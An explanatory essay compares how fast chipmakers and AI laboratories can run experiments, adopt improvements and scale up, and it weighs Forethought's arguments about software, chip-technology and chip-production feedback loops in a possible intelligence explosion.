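An experiment on a small language model can be over in minutes, but chip engineers usually have to wait for wafers. Finishing a wafer takes 12 weeks on average, and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, according to a 2021 explanation by the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American chipmakers' trade body, reprinted on the trade site EMSNow. For 2-nanometre wafers, *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives a typical time of 120 days.

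Wafers spend most of their production time waiting for machines, according to the engineering website EmbeddedRelated. Engineers estimate one to two days for each mask layer. A 7-nanometre process without EUV lithography has 80 to 85 layers, so a wafer would take between 80 and 170 days.

Wafers wait because factories keep their expensive machines busy. In the simplest textbook queue, with one machine and random arrivals, the average wait is *u*/(1 − *u*) times the processing time, where *u* is the share of time the machine is busy. The wait is 4 times the processing time when *u* is 80 per cent and 19 times when it is 95 per cent. SIA's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022) counts anything over 80 per cent as full use and reports that factories ran at over 95 per cent during the chip shortage of 2021. Real factories have shorter queues than this model because they have many similar machines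 and schedule them carefully, but they still have to choose between quick trials and high output.

Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in 2022 to make 2-nanometre chips, has chosen to speed up trials by processing wafers one at a time instead of in batches. It claims to finish wafers in 50 days, or 15 for urgent lots, but had not started mass production when it made this claim. Tom's Hardware's *Japanese chipmaker Rapidus begins test production of 2nm circuits* points out that with this method some machines process fewer wafers and the equipment costs more.

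| Trial | Time |
|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | under 2 minutes |
| One run at 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single accelerator | 7 hours |
| Hugging Face's standard test | 1.5 days |
| Rapidus's urgent 2-nanometre wafers (claimed) | 15 days |
| Rapidus's ordinary 2-nanometre wafers (claimed) | 50 days |
| Average wafer, all processes | 12 weeks |
| Typical 2-nanometre wafer | 120 days |
| GPT-4.5's final training run (estimated) | 90–165 days |

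A chipmaker must go through several such waits in a row. Semiconductor Engineering's *Semiconductor Process Development* describes a three-month cycle for an advanced process, with two months to make the wafers and one to study them and revise the recipe. A process typically needs 8 to 12 cycles at $45 million to $50 million each, or two to three years and $360 million to $600 million in total. These figures may be high, because the article promotes software that would reduce the number of cycles.

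In the three months a chip cycle takes, a machine-learning team could run Hugging Face's standard test 60 times in a row, using each result to choose the next test. For the price of one chip cycle, it could also pay for about 540 careful comparisons at 10²² FLOP. A chip cycle tests many changes at once on different wafers, so engineers learn more from it than from one training run, but they can't use the results to choose more experiments until the cycle ends. Chip History's *Faster learning cycles* goes further and argues that speed matters far more than money, partly because engineers lose track of their reasoning while they wait.

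Noise slows progress in both fields. Chip engineers often split a batch of wafers, change one step for half of them and compare the yields. *The Impact of Process Noise on VLSI Process Improvement* (Bohn, 1995) used data from five factories to study how random variation obscures the results of these comparisons, and concluded that factories with less variation can learn faster. Random seeds add similar noise to machine-learning experiments, but researchers can repeat a small run the same afternoon.

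Both kinds of trial also compete with paying customers for equipment. *Increasing Experiment Velocity in a Production Environment* (Rastogi, 1999) describes an Intel development factory that had to run experiments on the same line as a demanding production schedule. AI companies similarly divide their chips between research and serving users.

The difference in speed mostly disappears at full scale. A company that can learn something only from a three-month training run has to wait for the result, much as a chip engineer waits for wafers.

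### Putting an improvement into use

A better algorithm can improve the output of every suitable chip a company already owns, but the company has to buy new chips to benefit from a better chip process, because the process improves only chips made after the factory adopts it.

Some software improvements take effect sooner than others. A company can use a faster kernel as soon as its engineers have checked it, but a new architecture usually helps only the next model, because the company has to train that model from scratch. Even then, the company needs no new building, and it can copy the trained model to thousands of machines.

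Some process improvements are also cheap, such as a better temperature setting on an existing machine, but a new node is far more expensive. Building a factory takes 18 to 24 months on average, according to SIA. Refitting an old factory avoids the need for a new building but still requires some new or upgraded equipment. TrendForce, a market research firm, reported that Samsung planned to convert its remaining 3-nanometre lines at one factory to 2 nanometres by the end of 2025, and that the change required upgrades to some key machines.

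SemiAnalysis, an industry newsletter, estimated that ten EUV scanners could support only about 15,000 of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers a month, because each wafer needs 30 to 35 EUV exposures. At $150 million each, those scanners would cost $1.5 billion. TrendForce projects 120,000 to 130,000 2-nanometre wafers a month for TSMC by the end of 2026, while the blog Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* gives a figure nearer 90,000. At SemiAnalysis's ratio, even 90,000 would take 60 scanners, more than the 48 that ASML sold in 2025. TSMC already owns many scanners and newer ones are faster, so it doesn't have to buy that many at once.

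The factory then has to raise its yield. Futurum Group's *Rapidus' IIM-1 Fab Construction is Completed* puts the time to reach a commercial yield at about a year for advanced processes and three to six months for mature ones. Customers who move a chip to another manufacturer typically face a delay of a year or more, because designers have to adapt the chip to the new process, according to the World Economic Forum's *When the chips are down* (2022).

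### Know-how and specialised suppliers

An AI company can record most of its method in files, apart from its researchers' tacit knowledge. A chipmaker's method also depends on machines designed by other companies and on how those machines behave in a particular factory.

Machines alone aren't enough to achieve high yields. In spring 2025, Clarke's *TSMC opens up 2nm wafer fab, races to mass production* reported yields of 60 to 70 per cent for TSMC's 2-nanometre process, while Samsung was struggling to reach commercial yields at 3 and 2 nanometres. Both companies can buy ASML's scanners. The yield figures come from industry reports, and chipmakers seldom publish data that would allow a fair comparison.

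Chipmakers also lose know-how they could have recorded. EE Journal's *Taming Process Development* (2009) opens with an invented conversation in which engineers need data from a colleague's experiment. The colleague didn't archive the data because other parts of the experiment had failed, and repeating the work will take a couple of months. An AI team can lose records in the same way, but repeating a small training run may take only a day.

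AI laboratories' equipment is also more flexible than chipmakers'. The same GPUs can train an LSTM or a Transformer, whereas a chipmaker that changes its transistor design may need new kinds of etching and deposition machines. A laboratory can rent GPUs for a week to try something unusual, but a chipmaker can't easily rent a complete 2-nanometre production line.

Algorithm research still depends on specialised suppliers indirectly, through the chips it uses. TSMC makes most leading AI chips and depends on ASML, which depends on Zeiss for its mirrors. An AI researcher can ignore this supply chain as long as new GPUs keep arriving.

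### Whether minds and computers are enough

People often argue that AI could speed up progress in algorithms more than progress in chips, because improving algorithms takes only minds and computers. In a careful version of this argument, Forethought, a research organisation, says software progress could be especially rapid because the limits of physical manufacturing wouldn't apply. The conclusion depends on four premises, each open to dispute.

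AI systems first have to be able to do the researchers' thinking. Forethought estimates that the chips needed to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and within a few years many millions. But it says an early system might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. At that rate, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts. More copies also don't help much if they choose poor experiments, as the agents did in tests by Kirgis and colleagues.

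Existing computers also have to be enough to run the experiments that improve algorithms. This is the weakest premise, because if better algorithms depend on more or larger experiments every year, the limits of chipmaking will also limit progress in algorithms. The findings of Gundlach and colleagues make this worry more serious, since most of the gain they measured came from methods that show their full benefit only as training runs grow.

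AI companies have been increasing their computing power much faster than chipmakers can build factories. SIA expected the world's chipmaking capacity to grow by just over 20 per cent between January 2020 and January 2022, while the industry was responding to a severe shortage. Capacity for the most advanced processes is growing faster. Borecraft reports that TSMC plans to increase its capacity for N2 and A16 by 70 per cent a year through 2028. If each wafer also provided 40 per cent more computing power each year, roughly the long-run growth in transistor density, the total computing power produced would grow about 2.4-fold a year. AI companies' recent growth of 3.3-fold a year is possible partly because they take a rising share of advanced wafers, which can't rise beyond 100 per cent.

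Forethought replies that researchers could learn more from small experiments. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. This example is only limited support, because predicting how one design will improve with size is easier than finding out whether a new design will keep its advantage. Forethought also suggests that research could move towards methods that need little training, or even towards AI that people or other AIs design explicitly instead of training. The elasticity dispute is largely about how far such changes can substitute for computing power.

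A third premise is that improvements take effect quickly. If every new generation needs months of training, research can't speed up much, however fast the researchers think. Forethought answers that a company could use part of each gain to shorten training runs. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, the company could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still give the model ten times as much effective compute. This works if researchers are willing to give up some effective compute for speed, and in a race they might well be.

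Finally, improvements must not become harder to find too quickly. Chips have the advantage here, because their estimated return to research is several times higher than that for algorithms. The case for faster progress in software therefore rests mainly on short trials and cheap adoption, and both advantages shrink as experiments get larger.

Extra researchers would probably improve algorithms sooner than chips, because software researchers can start hundreds of small experiments on the day they arrive. It is much less certain that they could keep accelerating progress for years on the same hardware.

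### If a rival had every document

Suppose a leading AI company gave a competent rival all its code, training data, settings and experimental records. A rival with as many chips could probably train a similar model within a few months, although its engineers would have to learn to run the code on their own cluster. If the company also gave it the model's weights, the rival could use the model almost at once. A rival with too few chips could understand the method perfectly but lack the computing power to repeat it.

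A chipmaker's rival would get stuck much earlier if it didn't already own the right machines. Rapidus is a rough example. It licensed 2-nanometre technology from IBM and sent engineers to work with IBM in Albany, New York. heise online's *Chip manufacturer Rapidus presents its first 2-nanometer wafer* dates the company's founding to August 2022. According to Converge Digest, construction began in September 2023, the first EUV scanner arrived in December 2024 and the factory had working transistors in July 2025. Mass production is due in 2027, about five years after the founding. IBM's process had never been in volume production, so Rapidus had less to copy than a company with TSMC's files would have.

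GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker that already had a factory, did better. It licensed Samsung's 14-nanometre process in April 2014, and graphics chips made with it went on sale in mid-2016. Samsung helped with the transfer, so a company with only the documents would probably need more than these two years. A rival's first obstacle is getting the machines, and the next is the slow work of raising the yield.

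### If the supply of chips stopped

If laboratories kept their current AI chips but couldn't get any more, the largest training runs would stop growing almost immediately, and so would the gains from running existing methods at larger scale. Small experiments could continue as before.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* models how slower growth in compute would affect AI progress. In its model, experimental compute is the only input to research, so progress in algorithms dies away once compute stops growing. If compute grows half as fast, abilities also improve half as fast. The paper measures ability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. Using OpenAI's projections of a slowdown in compute spending, it forecasts that time horizons will reach one month in 2033 instead of 2029. METR later measured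 faster progress since 2024 than the trend behind these dates, so the four-year delay is more informative than the dates themselves.

If this model is right, time horizon should rise with training compute along a similar straight line (on logarithmic scales) for any family of language models that share the same algorithms. In the paper's test, the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families fit this prediction fairly well over about four orders of magnitude, with some levelling off among the largest models. The test is limited because two families are too few to show much about future ones, and other theories predict the same lines.

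An appendix adds research staff to the model. In the long run, algorithms then improve at the rate

*g_A* = (λ/β) · [(1 − α) · *g_E* + α · *g_L*]

where *g_E* and *g_L* are the growth rates of experimental compute and labour, and α is labour's weight. To use round figures from earlier estimates, take a return to research (λ/β) of 1 and a weight of one third for labour, and suppose that compute and staff both triple every year. Algorithms then also become three times as efficient each year. If compute stops growing and hiring continues, the yearly improvement eventually falls to 3^(1/3), or about 1.4×. With λ and β both equal to 1, it would have fallen to about 2× after the first year.

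This formula assumes an elasticity of 1, so the slowdown would be worse if compute and researchers are strong complements. It also leaves out the separate loss from training runs that no longer grow.

For chipmakers, the equivalent would be to stop the supply of new production machines. Existing factories could keep raising yields and adjusting their recipes, probably for years. Work on the next node would stop first, because it usually needs machines that can do something the old ones can't. If factories stopped making chips, engineers would also lose the failed chips they learn from.

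### If hiring stopped

In the same formula, freezing the number of AI researchers while compute continues to triple lowers the long-run improvement from 3× to 3^(2/3), or about 2.1× a year. Freezing chips would lower it much more, because compute has twice the weight of labour in this example. Each existing researcher would have more computing power, and AI assistants could do some of the work that new researchers would have done. The first projects to stop would probably be those that need people's attention more than chips, such as checking doubtful results or creating training data in new fields.

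A hiring freeze at a chipmaker might hardly affect the long-run trend for years, because research effort has grown slowly anyway. The effects would appear first in new factories. TSMC is introducing N2 in five factory phases within a year, Borecraft reports, and each phase needs experienced engineers to find its faults. If those engineers come from existing factories, learning there suffers, as Hatch and Mowery found in their study of new processes. The company would then have trouble protecting both its current yields and its expansion.

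### Algorithms that help to make chips

Chipmakers depend on algorithms, especially in lithography. When a pattern is smaller than the wavelength of the light, the image blurs and sharp corners print as round ones. Computational lithography calculates a distorted mask whose image is close to the intended shape. This helps engineers reduce the factor *k* in the formula for the smallest printable pattern.

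Computing a chip's masks takes an enormous amount of calculation, because there are dozens of them and each contains billions of shapes. In 2023 Nvidia announced cuLitho, software that runs this calculation on GPUs. Nvidia, which sells the GPUs, claimed that 500 of its GPU systems could do the work of 40,000 conventional ones, and that a mask that had taken two weeks to compute would be ready overnight. The saving is plausible because the work divides easily among many processors. TSMC adopted the software.

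Simulation can also replace some test wafers. SEMI, an industry association, has described "virtual fabrication", in which software models every step of a process. Engineers can run the equivalent of thousands of wafers in days instead of months and try settings that would be too risky or expensive in a factory. The software works best for faults that its makers know how to model. Engineers still have to measure real wafers to set up the model and find the problems it leaves out.

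The evidence on AI for chip layout is more disputed. In a 2021 *Nature* paper, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google described a reinforcement-learning system that decides where to put a chip's large blocks. They reported that in under six hours it produced layouts at least as good as those that could take human experts months. Google says it has used the method for several generations of its AI chips.

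In 2023 Andrew Kahng's group at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the method and found that older search techniques and commercial software generally did better. Google's researchers replied that Kahng's group had not first trained the system on earlier chips, as the original method required, and had given it much less computing power. *Nature* reviewed Google's paper and did not retract it, but published an addendum in 2024.

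Outsiders can't easily settle this dispute because Google owns the layouts on which it bases its strongest claims. The dispute resembles the one over new optimizers, where results depended on how carefully researchers had tuned each method. Resolving it would take a public comparison on modern chips, with full pre-training and a strong commercial rival. Even if Google is right, better layout shortens only one stage of design, and a wafer would still spend 120 days in the factory.

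### Forethought's three feedback loops

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought consider what would happen if AI could do all of this work. They describe three loops, in which AI improves AI software, improves chip technology, or increases chip production. Each loop produces more or better AI, which can do more of the same work. An intelligence explosion might involve the software loop alone, the software and chip technology loops, or all three.

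They expect the software loop to have the shortest lag because new software runs on existing chips. Better chip technology takes longer because the new chips have to be manufactured, and expanding production takes longest because it requires new factories. Current figures support this order. A small software experiment takes hours, and a full training run takes months. Ishimaru, of Rapidus, says a specialised chip takes about three years to go from concept to shipment. A new factory takes 18 to 24 months to build and about another year to reach a commercial yield.

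Forethought's earlier report uses a toy example to show what makes a loop accelerate. One AI system writes one research paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, so the same chips can run two systems. If each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each needs only 1.5 times as many, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Taken literally, efficiency in the second case becomes infinite after eight months.

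A fixed lag changes that result. If every doubling also requires a month of retraining, progress can't exceed twelve doublings a year. That would still be a gain of about 4,000-fold a year, so the lag alone doesn't make the software loop harmless. If each doubling of chip production required two years of construction, production could double at most once every two years, however capable the AI systems were.

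The case against the three loops is therefore strongest for chips. Davidson and his colleagues can answer that today's delays reflect human labour and cautious investment. Abundant AI workers and robots might build factories around the clock, and better simulation might reduce the 8 to 12 process cycles. Other delays would be harder to remove, because each layer has to go onto the wafer before the next and making the mirrors for one scanner takes months.

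Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the software loop could yet sustain itself in 2026. They also note that limits on electricity, capital or the size of the economy may constrain growth in computing power, and that politics and regulation could slow the use of new systems. However, AI that raises economic output would help pay for more chips and data. That economic loop could relieve the shortage of compute, but only as fast as companies can use the money to build factories.

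The slow loops may nevertheless last longer once they start. Research has had higher returns for chips than for algorithms, and chipmakers can build more factories as well as develop new ideas. Software on fixed hardware could improve very fast for a year and then run short of useful experiments, while growth in chip production might take several years to become noticeable and then continue. Governments could much more easily see the slow loops coming, because factories take years to build and appear in satellite photographs. Forethought recommends that AI companies measure their own software progress and disclose it to trusted outsiders so that the software loop can be detected early.
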